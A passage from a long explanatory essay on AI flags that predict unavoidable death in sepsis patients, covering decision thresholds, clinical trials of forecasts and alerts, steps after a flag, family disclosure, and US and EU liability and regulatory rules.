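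Those who favour 1% can reply that L is usually much larger than B. A wrong withdrawal is permanent, but a team that continues treatment today can still stop tomorrow, when it will know more. Sedation can ease much of the suffering in the meantime. Half of the patients whom Atkinson and colleagues' program predicted would die did so within two days. Most of the burden may fall on a few patients, such as the 12 who accounted for most of the potential savings in Teno and colleagues' study. Six of the 12 were under 51, and one lived for ten months.

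One could also reject any fixed threshold. Prince and colleagues cite Julian Savulescu, a co-author of their paper. He argues that because doctors can never guarantee that treatment will fail, and stopping it leads to something worse, they should generally presume that continuing is in the patient's interest. This is persuasive when the patient wants to live almost no matter what and feels little pain. It is weaker when treatment causes serious suffering, because she may prefer a peaceful death to a tiny chance of survival.

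Because B and L depend on what the patient values, no single threshold can be right for everyone. A public threshold could still limit what doctors may do without consent, and the permanence of death is a good reason to set that limit very low. Clinicians seem to agree, at least about coma. Those surveyed internationally by Steinberg, Callaway and colleagues in *Prognostication after cardiac arrest* wanted a false positive rate of no more than 0.1% for withdrawing treatment. The researchers doubted that current tests could achieve this.

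Even that rate might not be strict enough in sepsis. If dead-end discovery cut its rate for long-lasting red flags from 0.5% to 0.1% and still flagged 92 patients who died, it would also flag about three survivors, or about one in 32 flagged patients.

Even when researchers agree on a threshold, they still need evidence that a rule meets it. *Termination of Resuscitation Rules and Survival Among Patients With Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2024 review of 43 studies, found too little robust evidence to recommend wide use of such rules, despite the common 1% standard. *Development of a national consensus guideline for termination of resuscitation* reports that researchers developing a new guideline in England reached a similar conclusion about the published rules.

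### Why an alarm needs a different threshold

For an alarm, the harms are almost the reverse. A false alarm takes up a doctor's time, while a missed one may mean losing the last chance to save the patient. If losing that chance is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, calling the doctor is worthwhile whenever the visit has more than a 5% chance of saving the patient. Most patients flagged at that threshold could be expected to live.

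At its most cautious published setting (α = 0.1), DistDeD flagged about 152 test patients who died and 749 who survived, so 83% of the flagged patients lived. Among the same test patients, DeD's yellow flags marked about 68 who died and 118 who survived. A hospital might tolerate these numbers if each flag led only to a quick check, but as a reason to stop treatment, either flag would be wrong more often than right.

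A threshold strict enough for stopping treatment would make a poor alarm. Atkinson and colleagues' program identified only 23% of the patients who died, and Jacobs and colleagues' program 15%, so a doctor who relied on either would get no warning for most dying patients.

Fatemi and colleagues' red-flag threshold weights false positives and false negatives roughly equally, which suits neither use. A hospital that wanted a flag for futility decisions would have to set a much stricter threshold. The published error rates would no longer apply, so the hospital would also have to test the new threshold on new patients who received full treatment.

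## What clinicians do with such flags, and what they should do

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what clinicians do with it. Nobody has published a trial in which doctors saw a dead-end flag while treating real patients. But researchers have given doctors other forecasts and warnings for more than 30 years, and many had no effect.

### Forecasts that changed nothing

The best-known example is SUPPORT, a study in five US teaching hospitals. Connors, Dawson and colleagues (1995) first followed 4,301 patients in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, and doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death.

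The researchers then randomly assigned groups of doctors treating another 4,804 patients to usual care or to extra help. Doctors assigned to extra help received estimates of each patient's chance of being alive on each day of the next six months, along with forecasts of disability and of the outcome of resuscitation. A trained nurse met repeatedly with the patient, family and staff to explain the outlook and ask about the patient's wishes.

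None of the five targeted outcomes improved. Doctors wrote do-not-resuscitate orders no more often and no earlier. The number of days patients spent in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death stayed about the same, and the result was precise enough to rule out a reduction of more than 13%. Forty per cent of patients in the intervention group discussed their wishes about resuscitation, compared with 37% of the others.

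In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) reviewed ten explanations for the intervention's failure, including that doctors ignored the nurses, that the intervention was too polite and that it started too late. They found each one inadequate. Several of the researchers had worked on SUPPORT, so they knew the trial well but were also judging criticisms of their own work.

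SUPPORT is evidence that accurate forecasts don't improve decisions by themselves. It also slightly weakens the worry that flags are self-fulfilling, because a forecast can't cause a death if doctors ignore it. But a doctor who ignores a forecast of a 40% chance of survival might still act on a warning that death is unavoidable.

*Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* (White, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports an Australian trial with 4,268 hospital patients, whose median age was 84. Trained auditors, not AI, used two screening tools to find patients who might be near the end of life. The patients' doctors then got a notice, which in one version was an orange flag beside the patient's name. The notice was meant to prompt doctors to review these patients' care and send fewer of them to intensive care.

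Intensive-care admissions did not clearly fall. The estimated change was one percentage point, and the data were compatible with anything from an eight-point fall to a one-point rise. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that reviews of patients' care seemed to move in the wrong direction. The researchers attributed this partly to the pandemic and partly to the design of the flags.

### Prompts to talk about a patient's wishes

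Forecasts have had more effect when they came with a specific request. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports on nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania where software estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians received a list of up to six patients who had upcoming appointments and a risk of at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider talking with the patient about the illness and the patient's priorities. A weekly email also showed clinicians how the number of these conversations they had held compared with their colleagues' numbers.

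The clinics adopted the prompts in a random order. Clinicians recorded a talk at 15.2% of high-risk patients' visits with the prompts and at 3.6% without them. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for 40 weeks and found that most of the increase lasted:

| | Without prompts | With prompts |
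|---|---|---|
| Talks at high-risk patients' visits | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Talks at other patients' visits | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolled in hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Among the last four outcomes in the table, which cover only patients who died, only the use of cancer drugs changed significantly. That result is less secure than the increase in talks. The raw figures imply that the odds of late treatment fell by about 30%, but the adjusted estimate was 75%. Only 24 patients received late treatment without the prompts, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and changes over time.

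These prompts worked without an accurate prediction of death. Only 35.2% of the high-risk patients had died by the end of the study. That matters little when a flag leads to a conversation, which a patient can have years before dying. If doctors had used the same list to decide whose treatment to stop, patients who would otherwise have lived could have died.

A trial in intensive care had more modest results. In *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients*, Courtright, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 3,500 hospital stays in which a patient with a chronic serious illness had been on a ventilator for at least 48 hours. They tested two prompts in the electronic record, separately and together. One asked doctors to write down how well they expected the patient to function in six months. The other asked whether they had offered care focused on comfort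 and, if not, why not.

None of the three versions changed the length of stay or hospital mortality. But the question about comfort care led to earlier comfort-care orders (after 3.6 days instead of 4.5) and more discharges to hospice (10.9% against 7.3%). The question about prognosis had neither effect when doctors got it alone. This fits with SUPPORT, but some differences could be due to chance because the researchers examined 22 secondary outcomes.

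PulmCCM's *Atrium Health and UPenn test pressuring doctors to offer more comfort care* objects that the prompt pushed doctors to justify themselves in front of colleagues, and notes that a quarter of the patients were under 57. Mortality was no higher at 30, 90 or 180 days, which is some reassurance. However, these doctors were not using software that flagged patients as beyond rescue. If a hospital attached the comfort-care question to such a flag, doctors would receive a pessimistic forecast together with a prompt to act on it, which is how a forecast can become self-fulfilling.

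*Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of such prompts. In the randomised trials, prompts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians would record a discussion of the patient's goals. They worked better alongside training or other changes than alone. But none of the 16 randomised trials had a low risk of bias. Only two of the 51 studies measured how good the communication was, and both found an improvement. A note in the record shows that a conversation took place, but not whether the doctor rushed it or confused the family.

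### Alerts that send a team to the bedside

Other alerts are meant to prompt a rescue attempt. Thomas Nahass and colleagues studied Epic's deterioration index at 11 New Jersey hospitals (*NEJM AI*, 2026). The software updates each patient's score every 15 minutes, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals. When a score reaches the highest-risk band, the software notifies a rapid response team, whose critical-care specialists go to see the patient.

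The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. After the hospitals introduced the system, the team was called in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, and in-hospital mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

In August 2026, Europa Press' *Una IA reduce un 18% la mortalidad de los pacientes hospitalizados* reported that an AI had cut hospital deaths by 18%. It was describing the same study, but 18% is the fall in the odds of death after adjustment for patients' risk. If mortality starts at 23.1%, that lowers it to about 19.8%, a reduction of roughly 14%, or three fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients.

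Three fewer deaths per 100 would be a large benefit if the alerts caused it. But the study compared patients before and after the change instead of randomly assigning hospitals to use the system, so other improvements in care could explain part of the fall. The high-risk group may also have changed. For example, nurses who knew about the index might have measured vital signs more often, which could have put some less sick patients in the top band. Hospital mortality also falls when more dying patients are moved to a hospice.

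The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Teams were called for about 12 more patients in every 100. If only those extra calls saved lives, more than one in four must have prevented a death, which seems implausible. Teams may also have reached other patients sooner, and the researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts and automatic calls.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* has a weaker design. Of 2,906 ward patients with an alert, doctors reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests were about half as common in this group as in the rest (1.06% against 2.07%). But doctors chose which alerts to act on, and they may have left alone patients already receiving comfort care. A patient whose heart stopped minutes after the alert, before anyone could respond, might also have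 been counted as ignored.

Researchers also disagree about whether more calls to rapid response teams are a good result. The New Jersey hospitals present an increase in calls as part of their success. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a study of 9,938 patients at one US centre, counts such calls as a bad outcome, along with transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. It reports that the share of patients who had any of the three fell by 10.4 percentage points. Either view of the calls could be right, so studies of alerts need to measure survival as well.

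Some randomised evidence suggests that alerts save lives. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, in which software analysed nurses' records in real time. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the software and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Older systems have a poorer record. A Cochrane review cited in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* found no consistent benefit to patients from combining early warning scores with rapid response teams.

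In sepsis, an alert can prompt one clear action, giving antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in which an early warning and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients whose care included the alert also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 with standard care.

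All this evidence supports using a flag to call for help, which is the intended use of dead-end discovery, but not using one to decide that help is pointless.

### How doctors respond to AI treatment advice

Doctors rarely accept or reject AI advice whole. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians made decisions about real sepsis cases with the help of AI recommendations. Some ignored the advice and some trusted it, but they often followed one part, rejected another or decided to wait, which the researchers call negotiation. For instance, a doctor might accept the suggested vasopressor dose but give less fluid.

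Explaining the advice generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI. This helps only when the advice is good, because a convincing explanation of bad advice could make a doctor less likely to reject it.

Researchers in London have tested how doctors respond to unsafe AI advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an experiment in a simulated ICU, where each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and was asked to prescribe fluid and vasopressor. The AI's advice was safe in some cases and deliberately unsafe in others. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that, in a similar simulation, doctors changed their prescription after seeing the AI's suggestion in 105 of 228 trials (46%).

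That figure shows that AI advice influences doctors, but it does not measure over-reliance, because changing a prescription is sensible when the advice is better. The doctors had prescribed widely different doses from identical information, so some probably had something to learn. Those whose first dose was far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital could not prevent over-reliance just by watching its most unusual prescribers.

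The largest of these experiments, from October 2026, is more encouraging. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then showed this imperfect advice to 228 US critical-care doctors in six complex cases:

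| | Optimal treatment chosen |
|---|---|
| Following the AI every time | 31.8% |
| Doctors who saw a less prescriptive form of advice | 42.9% |
| Doctors who saw a simple recommendation | 56.3% |

The doctors did not follow the AI blindly. They did better with the more direct advice, which is surprising because vaguer advice would seem to leave more room for their own judgement. Perhaps doctors find it easier to disagree with a definite dose.

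If so, the result may not carry over to a dead-end flag. A doctor who doubts a recommended dose can give half of it and check the patient's blood pressure within the hour, but a warning that nothing will help allows no similar compromise. None of these experiments gave doctors a false warning that a patient was beyond rescue. Researchers could easily test this with the Amsterdam team's 25 invented cases by showing such a warning to half of the doctors and comparing how many in each half chose to withdraw treatment.

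### What to do when a flag appears

Fatemi and colleagues write that their work "should never be used in isolation to exclude patients from being treated". They add that a flag reflects the errors and biases of its training data and should not be read as a decision to treat or not to treat. The warning is right, but the words "in isolation" make it too narrow. A doctor who already suspects that treatment is hopeless could say that the flag merely confirmed the suspicion, even if the suspicion alone would not have been enough to stop treatment.

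So the steps that follow a flag need to produce new evidence. Nobody has tested the whole sequence below, but most steps come from existing practice or researchers' proposals.

The treating doctor should first check the data. Fatemi and colleagues filled gaps in their records with values from similar patients, so a flag may rest partly on a result for a blood test the patient never had. The doctor should also check for existing limits on treatment. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes software in New Jersey that does not send an alert if the patient is already receiving comfort care. Dead-end flags should follow the same rule, since a flag may reflect the decision to stop treatment rather than the disease.

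The next step is to look for a reversible cause, which is what the developers want a flag to prompt. For the invented 71-year-old, the team might scan her abdomen for a continuing leak, review her antibiotics and ask a surgeon about a second operation. The software doesn't evaluate any of these options. If the warning concerns a particular dose, the doctor should ask whether a different dose would be safer. Fatemi and colleagues note that doctors in acute care tend to overtreat, so the safer dose may be a lower one. But because of confounding, the doctor needs a reason beyond the flag before changing the dose.

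If the outlook still seems hopeless, the doctor should ask for a second opinion from a doctor who has not yet seen the flag. The 2015 dispute procedure already requires a second opinion. The second doctor could write down an estimate before seeing the flag, as doctors in the London simulation prescribed before they saw the AI's advice. Keeping the flag hidden will be hard if it appears on a bedside monitor, so the hospital could send it only to the treating doctor.

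Sviri and colleagues suggest a time-limited trial when the outlook is unclear. In the 2021 sepsis test, about 12% of patients with a long-lasting red flag lived, so a flag of that kind leaves the outlook unclear. An invented example shows how much a trial could help. Suppose that doctors treat 100 flagged patients for three more days and then look for agreed signs of improvement:

| After three days | Would survive with continued treatment | Would die anyway |
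|---|---|---|
| Already dead | 0 | 40 |
| Improving | 10 | 8 |
| Not improving | 2 | 40 |

If doctors stopped treatment when the flag appeared, 12 patients who could have lived would die. If they waited three days and stopped only for those who were not improving, two such patients would die. Waiting would mean up to three more days of intensive care for the 88 who would die anyway. The two deaths are nearly 5% of the 42 patients who were not improving, which is too many for anyone who accepts a 1% threshold. Some families would reasonably ask for a second trial.

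The agreed signs should be changes in the patient, such as a falling need for vasopressors or the return of kidney function. The flag would be a poor test, because the software also learns from the doses doctors choose, and an error that caused the first flag could easily cause the next one. The team should also keep giving full treatment during the trial, or they will learn little about whether the patient could have recovered.

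Doctors should meanwhile talk with the patient, or with her son if she cannot take part. The cancer trials suggest that clinicians can start such talks long before they are sure of the outcome. They should first ask what she would want from treatment and which disabilities she could accept, since those answers matter whether or not the flag is right. Extra support for families may also help. *Impact of a family support intervention on hospitalization costs and hospital readmissions* describes an earlier trial in which support from the ICU team improved surrogates' ratings of care and shortened hospital stays. The support did not change surrogates' psychological symptoms six months later, and a shorter stay is not always a benefit, because it can mean that the patient died sooner.

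The doctor should then record what the flag changed, if anything, and the reasons for any limit on treatment. The record should distinguish a limit based on the patient's refusal from one based on a poor prognosis. These notes would provide the tracking that Balcarcel and colleagues recommend, and would let researchers later separate the deaths that followed each kind of limit.

Finally, the hospital should follow up flagged patients whose treatment continued, as Wilkinson proposes for anyone with a poor prognosis. Intensive care staff may never hear that a patient they had given up on went home. The Pennsylvania clinics emailed clinicians weekly about their own performance, and a hospital could likewise email doctors about which flagged patients had survived. This would cost little and would help keep doctors from growing more pessimistic.

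### Should families be told about a flag?

Honesty is the main reason to tell families about a flag. If the flag influenced a doctor's recommendation to stop treatment, the family needs to know about it to judge the recommendation properly. A son who later learns that software had marked his mother as beyond rescue, and that nobody told him, might never trust the hospital again.

The case against telling families about a flag is that they could easily misunderstand it. The term "dead end" sounds final, but a red flag may mean only that the patient resembles other patients, many of whom died. Even after a careful explanation, the son might believe that a computer has proved his mother will die, and agree to stop treatment when she still has a chance. He might also feel guilty if he decides to continue.

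Patients in the cancer trials may not have known that software had prompted their doctor to talk with them. The ethics board waived consent because the study posed minimal risk, which was reasonable for a reminder to have a conversation. Not telling patients would be much harder to justify for a flag that affects whether a ventilator stays on.

Whether clinicians should tell the family about a flag probably depends on how it was used. If it only brought a doctor to the bedside sooner, the family does not need to hear about it any more than about other alarms, though staff should answer truthfully if asked. Once it contributes to a recommendation to limit treatment, the doctor should disclose it. Hospitals may also be legally required to disclose it.

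How the doctor tells the son about the flag matters as much as the decision to tell him. The doctor could say that in the hospital where researchers tested the flag, about 12 of every 100 patients with a long-lasting flag lived, rather than that the computer thinks his mother cannot recover. The doctor should add that more might have lived if nobody had stopped their treatment, that the software uses no information about surgery, and that two doctors have examined his mother. If the doctor cannot explain the flag this plainly, the doctor should leave it out of the recommendation.

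## Who answers in law when a flag is wrong

A family that sues over a death it blames on a wrong flag will usually claim negligence. The family must prove that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. According to Scope, a Stanford blog, AI software seldom appeared in legal decisions, so Mello and Guha analysed more than 800 injury cases to see how judges might treat it. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), they call the signals from the case law "somewhat faint".

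Flags for unavoidable death are still research tools, so the two claims that follow are invented.

### A doctor stops treatment after a false flag

Suppose a red flag appears for the 71-year-old with sepsis. Her doctor tells her son that nothing can save her, the son agrees to stop treatment, and she dies within the hour. In fact she had a 12% chance of surviving with continued treatment, about the same as patients with a long-lasting red flag had in the Boston test.

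Duty is easy to establish because doctors and hospitals owe care to the patients they treat. To decide whether the doctor breached that duty, the court would ask what a reasonably competent intensive-care doctor would have done. Consulting software is not negligent in itself, but this doctor would struggle to explain why nobody scanned the patient's abdomen or asked for a second opinion, especially as the developers warn against using a flag in isolation. The son might also claim that his consent was not properly informed, since the doctor told him that death was certain. The immunity in the Texas futility statute would probably not protect the doctor, who never used the statute's procedure.

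Causation is much harder to prove. Under the usual rule, the son must show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Turning off the ventilator clearly caused the patient to die that afternoon. But with a 12% chance of survival, she would probably have died within days anyway, so he cannot recover for the years she might have had. He can recover only for the loss of a few days under sedation, and a jury might award very little for that.

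In its defence, the hospital can also present the flag that led the doctor to stop treatment as evidence that the patient was dying anyway. Her death after treatment stopped does not show whether she would have survived with it, so her son needs an expert to estimate her chances, probably from records that include many other patients whose treatment was withdrawn.

In *Hicks v. United States* (1966), a federal appeals court criticised this kind of defence. A doctor had sent home a woman with a blocked bowel, and she died. The court said that a defendant whose negligence ends a patient's chance of survival should not be allowed to speculate about how small the chance was. The remark fits the son's case well, but the experts in *Hicks* had testified that prompt surgery would have saved the woman, so the court did not have to decide how to treat a 12% chance.

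### Paying for a lost chance

Some courts avoid the all-or-nothing result by treating the lost chance as the injury. The family must still prove that negligence probably reduced the patient's chance, but the award is then a share of full damages. The two rules give very different totals if doctors negligently stop treating 100 flagged patients and nobody can tell which of them would have lived:

| Patients who would have lived | Full awards under the usual rule | Total paid for lost chances, in full awards |
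|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 |

In the second row, negligence kills 40 people, and under the usual rule none of their families receives compensation for the lost years. In the third, all 100 families receive it, including 40 whose relatives would have died anyway. Many courts that pay for lost chances keep the usual rule when the chance was above 50%, so they would also compensate all 100 families in the third row in full.

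*Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), decided by the highest court in Massachusetts, shows how the calculation works. A doctor had failed to detect a man's stomach cancer when he had a 37.5% chance of survival. The jury put full damages at $875,000, so the award for the lost chance was

$875,000 × 0.375 = $328,125.

If full damages were the same, a 12% chance would be worth $105,000. Paying expert witnesses could use up much of that, and full damages for a very sick woman of 71 might be lower.

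The award also depends on which estimate of her chances the court accepts. In the earlier example of a self-fulfilling model, retraining lowered one group's predicted survival from 30% to 5% because doctors had stopped treating those patients. A court that relied on the retrained model would award $43,750 instead of $262,500, so the hospital would owe less because it had withdrawn treatment from earlier patients.

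Courts disagree about whether to award damages for lost chances. Washington's Supreme Court allowed a claim in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), where a late diagnosis had reduced a man's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. The Texas Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in *Kramer v. Lewisville Memorial Hospital* (1993). Britain's House of Lords also rejected it, by three votes to two, in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where the patient's chance had fallen from 42% to 25%. Nevada's Supreme Court accepts such claims only when the lost chance was substantial, which could exclude many flagged patients.

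Opponents of damages for a lost chance of survival object, fairly for any single award, that a defendant may have to pay when the negligence made no difference, since most patients with a small chance would have died anyway. But a futility flag picks out patients whose chances are well below 50%, and the usual rule requires proof that the patient would probably have survived with proper care. Under that rule, a hospital could carelessly stop treating all of them and almost never pay for the years they lost.

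### A doctor ignores a true flag

In the second claim, the software correctly warns that a large dose of fluid is likely to leave the patient impossible to save. Her doctor dismisses the warning and gives the dose, and she dies.

The duty is the same, but breach is harder to prove than in the first claim. No professional standard requires doctors to follow dead-end flags, and a careful doctor could reasonably distrust software that nobody has tested at a second hospital. The family would do better to argue that the doctor should have noticed her swollen lungs and falling oxygen without any software. The log would still matter as evidence that the doctor received a warning at a certain minute and did nothing.

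If AI flags prove effective, a hospital might have to defend not having one. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* points out that older decision-support software has prevented injuries and malpractice claims, so a failure to adopt new tools could eventually count as harmful.

To prove causation, the family must show that a different dose would probably have saved her. Take the earlier example in which 36 of 40 patients given a large dose died, compared with half of similar patients who did not receive it. Even if confounding explains none of the difference, and the dose saved nobody who would otherwise have died, the chance that the dose caused a particular death is only

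(0.90 − 0.50) / 0.90 = 44%.

The family would lose under the usual rule. The dose raised her risk of death from 50% to 90%, and the risk would have to double for there to be a 50% chance that the dose caused her death. A court that compensates for lost chances could award 40% of full damages, because the dose cut her chance of survival from 50% to 10%. The family's experts would first have to persuade the court that the dose had this effect. A correct warning is not enough to prove it, because a flagged dose may be no worse than the alternatives.

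If the software correctly marks the patient's state as a dead end, a claim over her death fails, because ignoring the flag cannot have caused it. The family could claim only for the suffering that further treatment added. Courts are reluctant to treat extra life as an injury. In *Anderson v. St. Francis-St. George Hospital* (1996), Ohio's Supreme Court refused damages for "wrongful living" after a nurse resuscitated a man who had asked not to be resuscitated.

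### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the United States, juries would decide many of these questions, and experiments suggest that AI advice affects jurors' judgments. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care offered no similar protection.

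In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge missed diagnoses. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed and no AI was involved, about 56% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist made the same mistake but an AI had spotted the bleed, about 73% did.

The second result weakens the legal position of the doctor who ignored the fluid warning. The first helps the doctor who stopped treatment less than one might expect, because advice protected doctors when it matched standard care, and stopping treatment before looking for a reversible cause is not standard. Neither experiment involved life support, and people answering an online survey do not hear witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. Still, a doctor who knew these results might follow a doubtful flag because ignoring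 it would look worse in court.

### Doctor, hospital and developer

The family could sue all three. The doctor answers for the clinical decision. The hospital usually answers for its employees' negligence, though many doctors in US hospitals are not employees. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by installing a flag without testing it locally or by adopting the published thresholds unchanged.

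A teaching case by Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, shows how much the hospital decides about the way an AI tool is used. In the case, a fictional sepsis tool scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk reaches 25%. Before the hospital bought the tool, nurses screened every patient at the start of each shift. If a patient with a predicted risk of 24% dies of sepsis, the nurse may have done what the hospital asked. The family would have a better case against whoever chose the threshold, or whoever decided that nurses could stop screening.

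Suing the developer is harder. US courts have often doubted whether software counts as a product, and a developer usually has a duty to warn the doctor, not the patient. JD Supra's *Leveraging Risk Management Frameworks* quotes Mello and Guha's article on another obstacle. In most states, a family that blames a complex product's design must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is difficult with AI.

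For an irreversibility flag, the family could at least name an alternative design, in which the developer treats outcomes after life support was withdrawn as unknown instead of counting them as unavoidable deaths. Proving that this design would have been safer would be harder, since accuracy figures could not distinguish between the ten coma models that Schoeffer and colleagues compared.

The developer will point to its warnings against relying on a flag alone, and a hospital that ignored them would carry most of the blame. A company that sold its flag as a way to reduce futile care could not use that defence.

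Contracts can shift the cost again. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) advises hospitals to assess the risk of each tool separately and to negotiate their licences with developers carefully. A hospital that agrees to cover the developer's losses may have to pay for a design error it could not have found. Such a clause only divides the cost between the hospital and the developer, and the patient's family can still sue either of them.

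### What the FDA regulates

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised twice in January 2026, explains which software escapes. It must meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or a series of repeated measurements.
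- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision without giving a specific diagnosis or directive.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation independently, and so not rely mainly on the software.

Time-critical software fails the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA adds that people over-rely on automated advice more when they have to act urgently. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision moved the time-critical test from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the agency's approach. The guidance still does not define "time-critical".

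A dead-end flag that calls a doctor to the bedside is almost certainly a medical device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm, software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn of deterioration, and software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide an immediate escalation of care.

The position is less clear for a flag meant to inform a decision to stop treatment. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant, if doctors use it for planning and shared decisions. A developer could similarly describe a futility flag as an aid to an unhurried conversation with the family, but none of the FDA's examples covers withdrawing life-sustaining treatment.

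The comparison with transplant planning software is weak. That software uses the patient's clinical characteristics and published evidence, while dead-end discovery analyzes a series of measurements with neural networks, and a doctor cannot easily review how they reach their results. The FDA should treat flags as devices whether or not they use the word "urgent", since those that don't could do more harm. The guidance is not binding, so a developer could argue that its flag is not a device.

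Device status also affects who can be sued. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. The court had already decided in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the more common route, in which a company shows that its device is similar to one already on sale, generally does not block them. A family harmed by a flag cleared by the common route could therefore sue its developer.

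### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software in its highest risk class if doctors use its output for decisions that could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. A flag that informs the withdrawal of treatment fits that description closely. Software in this class needs an assessment by an outside body, which makes it high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate enough. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs. If a system keeps learning after it is on the market, its developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs. This duty would apply to a developer who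 retrains a self-fulfilling flag on patients whose treatment stopped because of it.

Hospitals and developers do not yet have to meet these duties. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed several of the Act's main obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

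The new Product Liability Directive applies sooner. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Flags sold earlier remain under the 1985 rules. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, a question US courts have not settled. A patient's family will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

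The directive also eases the burden of proof. A court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect, a causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume them if the family shows they are likely. The developer can rebut the presumption.

The directive should help a family show that a flag was badly designed. It may help much less if the patient would probably have died anyway, because the developer can point to her medical record, and it is hard to show that a flag "likely" caused her death when she had a 12% chance of survival. National courts will have to decide whether a lost chance counts as harm. National negligence law still governs claims against the doctor, because the directive covers products, not medical care.

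When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, as well as how its maker intended them to. A developer may therefore still be liable if tired doctors predictably treat a red flag as permission to stop treatment, even if a warning on the screen tells them not to.

### State laws on disclosure and coverage

Texas has gone furthest towards requiring doctors to tell patients about AI. Since September 2025, Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations to disclose it and to review the records it creates. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure to the patient or the patient's representative when a provider uses AI in treatment. In an emergency, the provider must disclose it as soon as reasonably possible. The invented patient's son should therefore learn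 that the hospital uses such software, but he might not learn from a general notice on admission that a flag had influenced the advice to stop treatment.

California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. It does not cover a flag on a doctor's screen.

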